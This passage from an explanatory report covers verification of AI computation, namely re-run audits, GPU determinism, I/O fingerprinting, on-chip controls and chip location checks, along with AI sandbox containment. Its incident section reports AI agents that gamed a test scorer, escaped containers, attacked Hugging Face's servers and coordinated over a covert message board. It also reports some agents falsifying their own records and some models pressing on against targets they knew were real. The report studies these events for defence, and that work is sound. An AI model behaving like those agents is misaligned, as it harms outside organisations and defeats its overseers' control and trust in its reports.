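about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind a service that handles two trillion tokens a day. Three server processors could do it without any GPU. Cankaya would multiply this by at least ten if software has to imitate a GPU's rounding. For 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens, the paper gives 275 processors before that multiplication, although its own assumption that processors run at 60 per cent of their peak speed gives about 460.

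A zero-knowledge proof would let an auditor check a computation without repeating it, but *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that running and proving a single inference of a 70-billion-weight model took about 14 hours.

### Why an honest repeat can differ

A mismatch between the reported output and the output of a repeat run is evidence of cheating only if honest runs would match, and on GPUs they often don't. *DiFR* cites a test in which researchers gave the language model Qwen-3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times, with settings that always choose the most likely token, and got 80 different outputs.

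The differences come from rounding, which can change a total when a computer splits up the same sum differently. How a GPU splits up a sum depends on how busy the server is. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the number of requests changes the shape of the tables that the GPU multiplies. The software library chooses different GPU routines, called kernels, for different shapes, and these can split up the sum differently. The change in each number is tiny, but it can decide which token the model picks when two are almost tied, and all the text after that may be different.

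Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, tested whether this variation is random by running unmodified software on rented NVIDIA GPUs. When the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs stayed the same, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results. Two cards of the same model, rented from different companies, also gave identical results. Changing the number of other requests in the batch usually changed the result, but changing their contents never did.

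Some models with weights compressed to small whole numbers were the exception. One routine for these models lets many parts of the GPU add to the same running total in whatever order they finish, so the order varies from run to run. Cankaya reports that such routines have become rare in software for running models. They haven't disappeared, though. In *Seal, Then Sample*, repeated GPU runs of a fixed model on a fixed input matched token for token in only 16 of 20 cases.

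Results can also differ between chip models. *Hawkeye* describes a calculation that returns 0 on NVIDIA's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100.

### Making the results match exactly

If correct runs of the same computation can give different results, an operator whose output doesn't match can blame rounding. The system described in *EigenAI* (2026), which settles disputes about AI outputs by re-running the computation, therefore requires correct runs to match bit for bit.

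One way to make outputs reproducible is to write GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, released a set of these in September 2025 and got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of a small model. Cankaya puts the resulting loss of throughput at about 20 per cent, while *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives 61.5 per cent for the first version and about 34 per cent after the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, improved it.

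Later papers report much smaller slowdowns. The Chinese developer DeepSeek states in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its routines for training and running models are deterministic and independent of batch size "with minimal performance overhead". This is the company's own claim, but it concerns a large model in commercial use. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) observes that many fast routines already give the same result at any batch size, and that results vary when the system switches between routines. Its method fixes the few values that determine which routine is used. On two models of 30 and 70 billion weights, each token took 4 to 17 per cent longer than with standard settings. Existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as standard settings.

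In *LLM-42* (2026), the server generates text with the usual fast routines, checks it with a fixed routine, and redoes any part that doesn't match. The operator can apply this to only the requests that need it, so the overhead depends on how many there are.

Developers also have their own reasons to want determinism. Xin and colleagues found that one kind of reinforcement learning stayed stable when the software that generated text and the software that trained on it gave identical results, but collapsed with the standard settings. DeepSeek uses determinism to track down bugs.

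The guarantee is easy to lose, however. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 83 published GPU routines from projects in which AI agents write the code, and found that 19 gave results that depended on the batch. Adding an automatic check while the agents were working raised the share of routines that passed from 67.6 to 91.9 per cent, so about one in twelve still failed. All this work concerns models that produce text. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of models that produce images, found no evaluation of an equivalent remedy for them.

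Cankaya proposes leaving the operator's software unchanged. The operator records the fixed details of the hardware and software, and the batch size each time the model runs, which adds one whole number per token. The auditor reproduces the operator's rounding on the same type of GPU or with an emulator that runs on ordinary processors.

Cankaya built the emulator using the rules for multiplication units that Xie and colleagues and Khattak and Mikaitis had worked out. GPUs also approximate functions such as exponentials with tables built into the chip, so Cankaya recorded the chip's output for every possible 32-bit input. This is feasible because there are only about four billion such inputs, whereas the multiplication units have too many to test them all. The emulator matched four models of NVIDIA GPU exactly on one main part of the network. On the other main part, which decides how much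 each token influences the others, it matched all 71 million numbers compared. These tests used a model with four billion weights and only NVIDIA chips. For very short texts, NVIDIA's newer chips sometimes use secret routines that the emulator doesn't cover.

An exact record of the rounding can also help reveal whether an operator ran unreported requests. If a company adds such requests to a batch, the other answers in the batch may differ slightly from what the reported batch size predicts. Routines whose results don't depend on batch size would remove this evidence, so an auditor might prefer operators to keep the ordinary routines. Even ordinary routines don't always provide the evidence, however. In Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting how the model read a prompt once the prompt was longer than about 4,000 tokens, and some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results when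 the model wrote answers.

### Tolerating small differences

An auditor whose setup differs from the operator's can measure how far apart their results are and check whether rounding could explain the difference. *DiFR* tests such a method.

To choose a token, a model scores every candidate, and the software adds random noise to each score and picks the highest. An auditor with the operator's random seed can reproduce the noise. Suppose the winning token in the auditor's run scores 7.31 and the token the operator reported scores 7.29. The difference of 0.02 could easily be rounding. If the reported token had scored 4.10, the difference of 3.21 would be hard to explain. The auditor averages these differences over many tokens and compares the average with what honest machines produce. Because the text already exists, the auditor can process it all at once, which is typically three to five times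 faster than generating it.

With a shared seed, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. The researchers then introduced faults on purpose. They measured success by AUC, a score on which 1 means that a test separates honest from faulty runs perfectly and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance:

| What the operator did wrong | How much text the auditor needed |
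|---|---|
| Compressed the weights from 16 bits to 4 | About 300 tokens for an AUC above 0.999 |
| Stored its working memory at lower precision | 1,000 to 5,000 tokens |
| Raised the randomness setting from 1.0 to 1.1, on a 30-billion-weight model | A few thousand tokens with the same type of GPU, but not reliably detectable across a mixture of types |

In a second version, the operator also sends a compressed fingerprint of the numbers inside the network. This detected the 4-bit weights from only two tokens. It can't establish that the model generated the text, because an operator could write any text and then run the model over it to get a valid fingerprint.

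When a second well-known program ran the 30-billion-weight model with the correct settings, its results differed from the reference about as much as those of the run with low-precision memory. The researchers left that program out of their main results for this model. A regulator would have to decide whether to allow the program and count machines running it as honest.

A method that tolerates differences is much better at finding systematic cheating than rare false records. The tests allowed one false alarm in every 100 honest samples. At that rate, an auditor who made 3,000 separate checks would get about 30 false alarms from an honest operator. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, the 3,000 checks would include only about three false records, and the auditor would have to find them among the false alarms. A company that gives every customer a cheaper model than it advertises is easier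 to catch, because every token adds evidence.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

Checking a computation by re-running it depends on accurate records, and so far the operator has written them. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a Secure Gateway Device that would create the records at the data centre's network connection instead.

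Every cable between the computers and the outside world would pass through such a device. In the usual arrangement, it would be just inside the gateway that removes the encryption protecting internet traffic, so that it handles readable data. For each packet of data, the following happens:

1. The device overwrites the parts of the packet's address label that the sender could have chosen freely, since they might carry a hidden message.
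2. It holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the timing carries as little information as possible.
3. It calculates a hash of the contents, usually for a group of packets together, and sends only the hash to the auditor.
4. The operator keeps the contents for as long as the agreement requires.

The auditor can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token in each, and the first two answers have 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The operator has to send both prompts and both answers to a separate, secure facility, which repeats the calculation, rebuilds the 150 packets and checks that they give the same hash. The auditor's staff never read the text.

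The operator and the auditor may be rival governments, and neither would trust a processor supplied by the other, so the design has no processor that both must trust. Where a cable carries hashes to the auditor, a passive glass splitter gives the operator a copy of the light signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving. Both sides contribute to the random numbers used to overwrite labels. Each commits to a number before either is revealed, so neither can steer the result. If the operator commits to 1011 and the auditor to 0110, they combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ, and get 1101.

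Nobody has built the device. The researchers have measured only a Python simulation, which processed about 39 million bits per second. They estimate that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, would send out 40 gigabytes (320 billion bits) per second, about 8,000 times the simulation's rate. Citing existing products, they argue that closing this gap is an engineering problem. Twelve hashing circuits on a reprogrammable chip costing about $4,000 could handle 410 billion bits per second, and other groups have built equipment that cleans up packet labels at 100 billion bits per second.

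The storage estimate is deliberately pessimistic. If every token travels in its own 200-byte package, a year of output comes to

2 × 10⁸ × 200 × 31.5 million seconds = 1.26 × 10¹⁸ bytes,

which would fill 45,000 hard drives costing about €22.5 million. That is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The auditor's hashes would take another 200 petabytes if there were one per token, but a hash for a single token would also be easy to reverse. The auditor could calculate the hash of each of the 200,000 or so tokens a model can produce and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens behind each hash.

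The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. If the auditor tolerates small differences when re-running the model, a dishonest operator has some choice over which tokens to send and can hide data in that choice. The researchers estimate from earlier tests that this leaks about 0.1 bits per token. At 2,000 tokens per second from each of 200,000 GPUs, the total is 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a terabyte of weights in under three days. Exact re-running would close most of this leak, so the design depends heavily on the work on determinism. The other leaks they estimate are far smaller, including one of about a thousand bits a day.

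The design also makes the large assumption that data can leave only through the monitored cables, so inspectors must rule out transmission by radio, power lines and heat. The device doesn't limit incoming data. It stops large results from leaving the building, but it doesn't prevent secret work inside, and a short message could still get out. An unmonitored data centre elsewhere would produce no hashes, a problem that Cankaya and colleagues leave to others.

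### Checking a training run from its checkpoints

Training is harder to check than answering prompts because one run can occupy thousands of chips for months, and each step depends on all the steps before it. Developers already save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals in case of a crash. An auditor can start from one checkpoint, repeat the training with the recorded data and settings, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

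In a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed checking which computation was run as part of a system for enforcing rules on AI. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would later take a sample of chips and ask the operator to account for every fingerprint with a training transcript, made up of the data, settings and checkpoints. A secret run on an inspected chip would leave a fingerprint that no honest transcript could explain. Because inspectors would miss secret runs on chips they never see, Shavit also proposed tracking chips from the factory onwards.

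Suppose a training run has 100 segments between checkpoints and the auditor repeats ten of them, chosen at random. If the operator faked 20 segments, the auditor has about a 90 per cent chance of repeating at least one of those. If the operator faked only one, the chance is 10 per cent. Random checks are weaker here than for prompts, because one faked segment could hide the use of forbidden data, while one false answer among millions usually does little harm.

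Repeating segments also takes a lot of computation. For a 100-day run on 100,000 chips, each segment is a day's work for the entire cluster, and an auditor with 1,000 chips would need 100 days to repeat one. Saving checkpoints more often makes the segments shorter but takes more storage. A smaller cluster would have to reproduce the way the original cluster divided its sums.

Checking training by exact matching requires the training to be deterministic. Cankaya's experiments only ran finished models, and the paper notes that several common training routines still add numbers in whatever order they arrive. DeepSeek has deterministic alternatives, and ByteDance measured a slowdown of less than 0.01 per cent from using such routines, so the software no longer looks like the main obstacle.

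Faulty chips may be a bigger problem. At the error rate derived earlier from Google's figures, this 100-day run would contain about 220 wrong outputs, or more than two per segment, so most segments of an honest run might fail an exact comparison. It would help to remove bad chips promptly and catch errors as they occur, which operators want to do anyway. Otherwise the auditor has to tolerate some mismatches, and a dishonest operator can blame its own on faulty chips.

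Shavit's idea has become a standard part of proposals for international agreements, but it has not been turned into a working system. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Three include re-running declared work, and four include some form of cryptographic proof of training.

### A second processor beside the chip

All the checks so far happen after the computation has run. In 2025, James Petrie and colleagues proposed building the rules into the hardware, an approach called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the main parts. A small guarantee processor next to the AI chip monitors every instruction and all the data going in and out. Both are inside an enclosure designed to resist tampering. The rules are software, so the parties to an agreement could change a limit without replacing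 the chips, though this gives a lot of power to whoever approves the updates.

To check whether a training run has exceeded a limit on operations, the guarantee processors would have to exchange their counts and add them up without counting any work twice. For example, the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If 10,000 chips each do 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on one model, they reach this total in about 29 days, but each chip has done only 10²¹, so no single chip can detect that the run has passed the threshold.

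Companies currently report such totals themselves. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check them.

Petrie had earlier suggested scattering thousands of tiny off-switches across the chip instead of using one guarantee processor. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Their number would make it hard to disable them all, but they would have no enclosure. The cheapest option is to adapt the counters that the H100 already has for measuring its own performance. Ansari considers these the weakest against a determined cheat because they were designed for debugging. A single guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of switches, but the whole scheme depends on it, and nobody has published how much it would slow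 the chip down.

Ansari cites one review that found no working prototypes of on-chip controls. Another review estimates that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the controls, and that it would take four more years before enough chips in use had them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about 20 million advanced AI chips already exist. None would contain a guarantee processor, so a secret data centre could use them.

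### Checking where chips are

Location checks, which answer the narrower question of where a declared chip is, are closer to use because of American export law. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other destinations, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions by reselling chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a check in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Researchers have built a rough prototype for the H100, and NVIDIA is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip's built-in software would cost under $1 million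 and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They warn that a skilled operator can distort the timing. A chip in a warehouse or in transit can't reply, and smugglers can keep a chip off the network, although its silence would be suspicious if a registry listed it. As a backup, they suggest requiring owners to send in randomly chosen chips, for example to a US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. Avellar and Grunewald still described it as a bill in September.

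### What experts think is ready

In a 2026 survey of these methods, Ansari grades 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". In another survey that year, Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a data centre can get before each kind of enforcement stops working.

| | Ansari | Koopmanschap and Barten |
|---|---|---|
| Works now | Cloud companies' usage records, rough estimates from power use, and recognising AI training when the customer cooperates | Inspectors, cameras and a power switch at declared sites, tracking of new chips from the few factories that make them, and finding large undeclared sites |
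| Needs more work | Identity checks on customers across several cloud companies, and recognising training that someone has disguised | Cheaper ways to let permitted work continue under inspection |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip. Proof of training and built-in enforcement are also among the least mature | Finding small or deliberately hidden sites |

Few measurements support these expert judgements. In one test, software correctly recognised AI training 95 per cent of the time across ten types of model, but nobody had systematically tested it against people trying to fool it. Ansari also found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten write that they "expect" their set of controls to be sufficient at declared sites, mainly because inspectors could always cut the power.

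The surveys agree that the more sophisticated checks built into chips aren't ready, but they disagree about how much this matters. Ansari considers it the central problem because a treaty would depend on those checks. Koopmanschap and Barten think simpler measures could be enough for a declared site in the meantime, at a higher cost. They expect an agreement to fail first because of undeclared sites.

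A data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which are unusual on a building of its size. A program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a whole installation of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The detection limit of 10,000 H100s comes from a single study with few small sites. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller data centres, but the limit assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the building.

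Sales records can narrow the search. Of the 20.2 million advanced chips, researchers have traced 15.7 million to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest can be traced too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and the same researchers had matched only 15 per cent of the chips to particular data centres.

One of the eight proposed agreements would require monitoring of any cluster with the power of 16 H100s, less than 1/600 the size of the sites that satellites can reliably find. Even that threshold might be too high for a ban on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical improvements used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had come up with about half of these improvements using less computing power than eight H100s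 provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all the clusters of that size in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret group would eventually need a bigger cluster to learn which of its ideas work at scale.

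## What incidents and working deployments show

Few people have used these verification methods outside research, but companies rely on containment every time they test a new model. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that AI agents under test had acted against real computers outside the test. All three had been measuring how well agents could break into computer systems, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to reveal the models' full ability.

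### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents worked in containers, which are sandboxes that share the kernel of the machine they run on. The containers had no direct internet connection, but the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them all use one internal service that fetched packages from the internet.

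According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began exploiting an unknown flaw in this service on 8 July and reached the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one compromised program to administrator-level access on several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

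The agents also used the package service to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the service as a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

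The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that a model had solved. This suggests that agents are much more likely to try to break out of a sandbox when they can't do the tasks they've been given.

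On 9 July, one agent took full control of the virtual machine that held its container. It tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then got out through the package service, which those controls allowed it to use.

On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape from one of the package service's containers and take over the machine underneath. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its own infrastructure was a separate target and that these actions did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

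An alert about unusual account activity that day led staff to the agents, and on 20 July they linked the agents to the Hugging Face breach. The agents had first reached the internet through the package service eight weeks earlier, on 26 May, and an internal team noticed at around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised another alarm, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

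### When the connection was already open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April.

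All three incidents took place in test environments run by Irregular, an outside company. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In the most serious incident, four runs attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and obtained several hundred rows of its data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In the third, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. None of the models exploited a complex flaw. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

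These incidents also test tailcalled's 2015 idea that an AI won't try to leave a box it doesn't know about. Here the models did damage outside the box because they thought they were still in it. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether the internet was real and decided it wasn't, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026. In all four runs of the first incident, an older model worked out that the company's systems were real but carried on anyway. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

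The UK institute AISI deliberately gave agents internet access in a cybersecurity test, which it ran 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), dates the activity to 25 to 28 July and says that the attempts failed and caused no known harm. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. About 8 per cent of runs included unauthorised actions. That is far higher than the rate in Anthropic's review, but the two aren't comparable because AISI's agents all had a working internet connection, while Anthropic counted every run in which a model might have found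 one.

OpenAI disclosed a further case in September, in which an agent got past its network restrictions.

### What gave way, and what hardware could have stopped

The table separates the two parts of OpenAI's July incident, because different layers failed.

| Incident | What failed | Could stronger isolation of the hardware have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | A shared package service with its own route to the internet | Only by disconnecting the service as well |
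| OpenAI, kernel escape on 19 July | The operating system kernel under a container | Probably, at that step |
| Anthropic, three incidents | The network configuration, which left the internet open | Only by physically disconnecting the machines |
| AISI, 122 runs | No barrier, because the test included internet access | No |
| OpenAI, September | Network restrictions | Only by physically disconnecting the machines |

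One way to isolate the hardware is to give the agent its own processor and memory, or to put a hardware barrier around them, as Guillotine and Airlock do. This would have helped most on 19 July, when the agents got through a kernel that they shared with other programs. If the container had been on a separate machine, the agents would have taken over only that machine. They would still have had its network connections, so further defences would have had to stop them from reaching other machines.

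A barrier around each agent's processor would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were allowed to send requests to the package service and the flaw was in that service. Airlock's supervisor would have checked every request against a list, but the list would have allowed the package service. A stricter list might have blocked the requests the agents used, if somebody had thought to forbid them.

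The other kind of isolation is an air gap. If OpenAI had copied the packages in beforehand and run the service with no outside connection, the agents could not have used the same flaws to reach the internet. They could still have used the service to exchange messages. To prevent that, OpenAI would have needed a separate copy of the service for each run, as Babcock and colleagues' rule against leaks between experiments would require.

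An air gap would also have stopped the Anthropic incidents, but only if it had been set up correctly. The people involved believed the machines were already offline. Staff can unplug the wrong cable as easily as they can change the wrong setting, although it is easier to check whether a cable is unplugged than whether a setting is correct.

AISI's test included internet access, so no container could have made it safe. The available defences were clearer instructions, limits on which sites the agents could contact, and human monitoring.

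### Why the absence of hardware attacks proves little

No agent in these incidents is known to have exploited a fault below the operating system, whether in a processor, a memory chip or firmware. The reports attribute the incidents to settings, network rules, flaws in the package service and a flaw in the Linux kernel.

Abdollahi and colleagues come closest to contradicting this. They write that incident reviews show agents bypassing isolation through "advanced side and covert channels", and cite an escape from a virtual machine. But they attribute the known escapes to configuration mistakes and software bugs. The message board at OpenAI fits Lampson's definition of a covert channel, since nobody had intended the package service for conversation, but the board also worked entirely in software.

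The attacks in these incidents went through the weakest layer, the software, and left the stronger layers largely untested, so we can't conclude from them that the hardware is secure. An agent trying to reach the internet has no reason to attack a processor when it can use a software flaw or an open connection. Attacks on hardware may become more worthwhile as laboratories fix the software.

There are also very few cases. Suppose that 30 per cent of all such incidents involved hardware. Six incidents chosen at random (OpenAI's two, Anthropic's three and AISI's one) would then all be free of it with probability

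0.7⁶ = 0.12, or about one time in eight.

All six incidents come from organisations that looked for incidents and published what they found, so they are not a random sample either. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to record them systematically.

Even the best-documented case has gaps. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and their remit excluded the takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure, where agents gained the deepest access. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were too many and too long for the investigators to read in full, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their data also missed a small fraction of the activity.

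In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had successfully falsified part of its own record, always on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

The transcripts provide some evidence against a deliberate hardware attack. They include the models' written reasoning, where OpenAI found that the models wrote very openly about their attempts to deceive the scorer, so an agent planning to exploit a memory fault would probably have written about it. But the transcripts wouldn't reveal an unplanned dependence on a physical effect, like the one in Thompson's circuit.

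### Trusted execution environments in commercial use

Commercial services have used hardware isolation for AI, but their aim was to protect customers' data from whoever runs the servers.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone or a Mac. Before sending a request, the customer's device checks an attestation of the server's software. It encrypts the request so that only servers running a version listed in a public log can read it. Apple also publishes the software so that outside researchers can check what it does.

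Microsoft rents out confidential virtual machines with an NVIDIA H100 GPU attached through its Azure cloud. The main processor attests to the state of the virtual machine, and the GPU attests to its own firmware and settings. The customer, or a service the customer trusts, checks both reports before releasing any data or keys.

Researchers at Phala Network, a company that sells confidential computing, reported in 2024 that the H100's confidential mode slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7 per cent, with almost no slowdown for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from moving data between the main processor and the GPU. Homomorphic encryption, by comparison, makes a model thousands of times slower.

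These services show that companies can afford to run large models behind a hardware barrier. They provide little evidence about whether the barrier would contain an AI that was trying to escape. A laboratory also cannot get Airlock's protection just by moving its agents onto these machines. Abdollahi and colleagues say that adapting Airlock to AMD or Intel processors would require those companies' cooperation.

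Attestation might have helped with one of the July failures. If Irregular's machines had reported their network settings along with their software, Anthropic could have compared the report with what it expected and found the open connection. This would have worked only if the measured settings covered every route to the internet, including routes through equipment outside the machine.

### What the laboratories changed

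Within a day of discovering its role in the attack, OpenAI required all agents in the affected research environment to run inside small virtual machines instead of containers alone, and at first blocked all their outgoing connections. It later removed the package service from that environment. The virtual machines reduce the trusted computing base, because an agent that breaks its own kernel still has to get past the hypervisor.

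The longer-term plan in OpenAI's report assumes that an attacker may compromise any single machine or service. High-risk code runs in virtual machines with two independent sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and another around the whole cluster. The plan also adds tripwires and stops programs from changing their own network limits.

OpenAI changed its monitoring as much as its isolation. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the company ran this test itself, after the incident, and improved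 the monitor knowing what had happened.

OpenAI had also "tested and validated" the original sandbox but evidently missed the flaws in the package service. Under Singh and colleagues' scheme, the sandbox's containment grade would therefore have depended on whether the assessor counted that service as part of the boundary.

At Anthropic, the main problem was having only one defence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on the test environment being configured correctly. Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and built a classifier that blocks a model's action if the model appears to be trying to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. It also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes.

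Outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to certain rules. The sandbox must have no internet access by default, and the tester must verify this before every test. The tester should also confirm that each task can be solved. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it has no access.

Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software to reach forbidden systems outside. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none had compromised anything beyond the sandbox.

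The virtual machine is the lowest layer at which either company describes a specific change. Moving from containers to virtual machines deals with the kind of kernel flaw that agents exploited on 19 July, and blocking connections deals with the failures that did the most harm. Neither change protects against a hypervisor flaw or a processor that leaks data between virtual machines.

Both companies also use their own models to look for weaknesses. Anthropic asks outside testers to tell the model under test to try to escape its sandbox, and to stop and report if it succeeds. Preferably, they run this test inside a second sandbox with no internet connection. A capable model may find flaws that people would miss. But it could also leave a flaw out of its report to keep an escape route, so a clean result is most convincing when a different model or a person has also attacked the same sandbox.

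## Arguments for and against relying on the hardware

The main attraction of working at the level of hardware is that a barrier that holds against every program, like the one in Rushby's proof, works without anyone knowing the model's goals. Nobody can yet reliably read those goals from a model's weights or answers. OpenAI, for example, moved its agents into virtual machines within a day, before it had a full account of why they had attacked Hugging Face.

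The argument applies to AI of any ability, as long as the barrier is complete. In *Hacking the Simulation*, Yampolskiy (2022) doubts that it can be. He asks whether people could escape if our universe were a computer simulation. He reasons that they should be able to, at least with the help of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person), because researchers have found that AI is impossible to contain in the long term. Conversely, if nobody can escape from a simulation, people should be able to contain AI.

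The first inference is weak, because the failure of many containers doesn't imply that every simulation has a way out. Yampolskiy himself expects a simulation built to hold dangerous agents to be much harder to leave than one built for entertainment. His observation that most known software has bugs is better evidence of a way out. He also thinks the easiest escape would involve help from someone outside, which is a problem with people rather than the machine.

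Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, notes that writers have been cautious about claiming that anyone could contain a much smarter mind against its will. He thinks it may still be possible to combine outside safeguards with an AI that has some motivation to stay contained. But this gives up part of the advantage of containment, because someone then has to get the AI's goals at least partly right.

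Hardware limits can also survive a takeover of the software. An AI that controls every program on its machine still cannot send data faster than the cable allows, or use a wire that isn't there. This protection already matters because today's agents can find software flaws, but an AI could still persuade someone to change the cable. Hardware also enforces crude rules, so software or people still have to judge the contents of the data it lets through. Hardware mistakes are slow to fix, because a laboratory that finds a flaw in its processors may wait years for new ones.

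### Testing many times, and adding layers

A container lets developers test a system, fix problems and retest it before anyone outside depends on it. Babcock and colleagues wanted containers mainly so that developers could do this with programs at every level of intelligence.

By the same arithmetic as for random audits, a system that passes 3,000 tests probably misbehaves less than once in 1,000 requests. At a rate just below that, a service handling ten million requests a day would still fail almost 10,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in use as it did in the tests, but an AI that can recognise a test might pass all 3,000 and then behave differently. Repeated testing is therefore most informative for systems that can't tell when they are being tested, or whose behaviour doesn't depend on it.

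Even an imperfect container can be useful as one defence among several. Turchin (2021) considers confinement a poor solution by itself, but thinks it could stop some treacherous AIs when added to other measures. His model borrows from nuclear power plant safety engineering, which uses several levels of defence. For AI, the levels include a design that fails safely and limits on what the system can do.

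If three layers each stop nine escape attempts out of ten, and they fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. If 5 per cent of attempts use a route that all three layers permit, about one in 20 succeeds, which is 50 times as many. OpenAI's package service was a route of this kind. A hardware layer therefore adds most when its weaknesses differ from those of the software above it, and very little when it has the same exceptions. Turchin's claim is about only some AIs. A superintelligence might look for a gap in every layer at once, which would make the layers' failures far from independent.

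### Answers that people act on

A useful AI has to produce output, and that output can do harm even if the container is flawless. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* examines oracles, confined AIs that can only answer questions, and warns that people can still fall into traps, be manipulated, or become dependent on the oracle.

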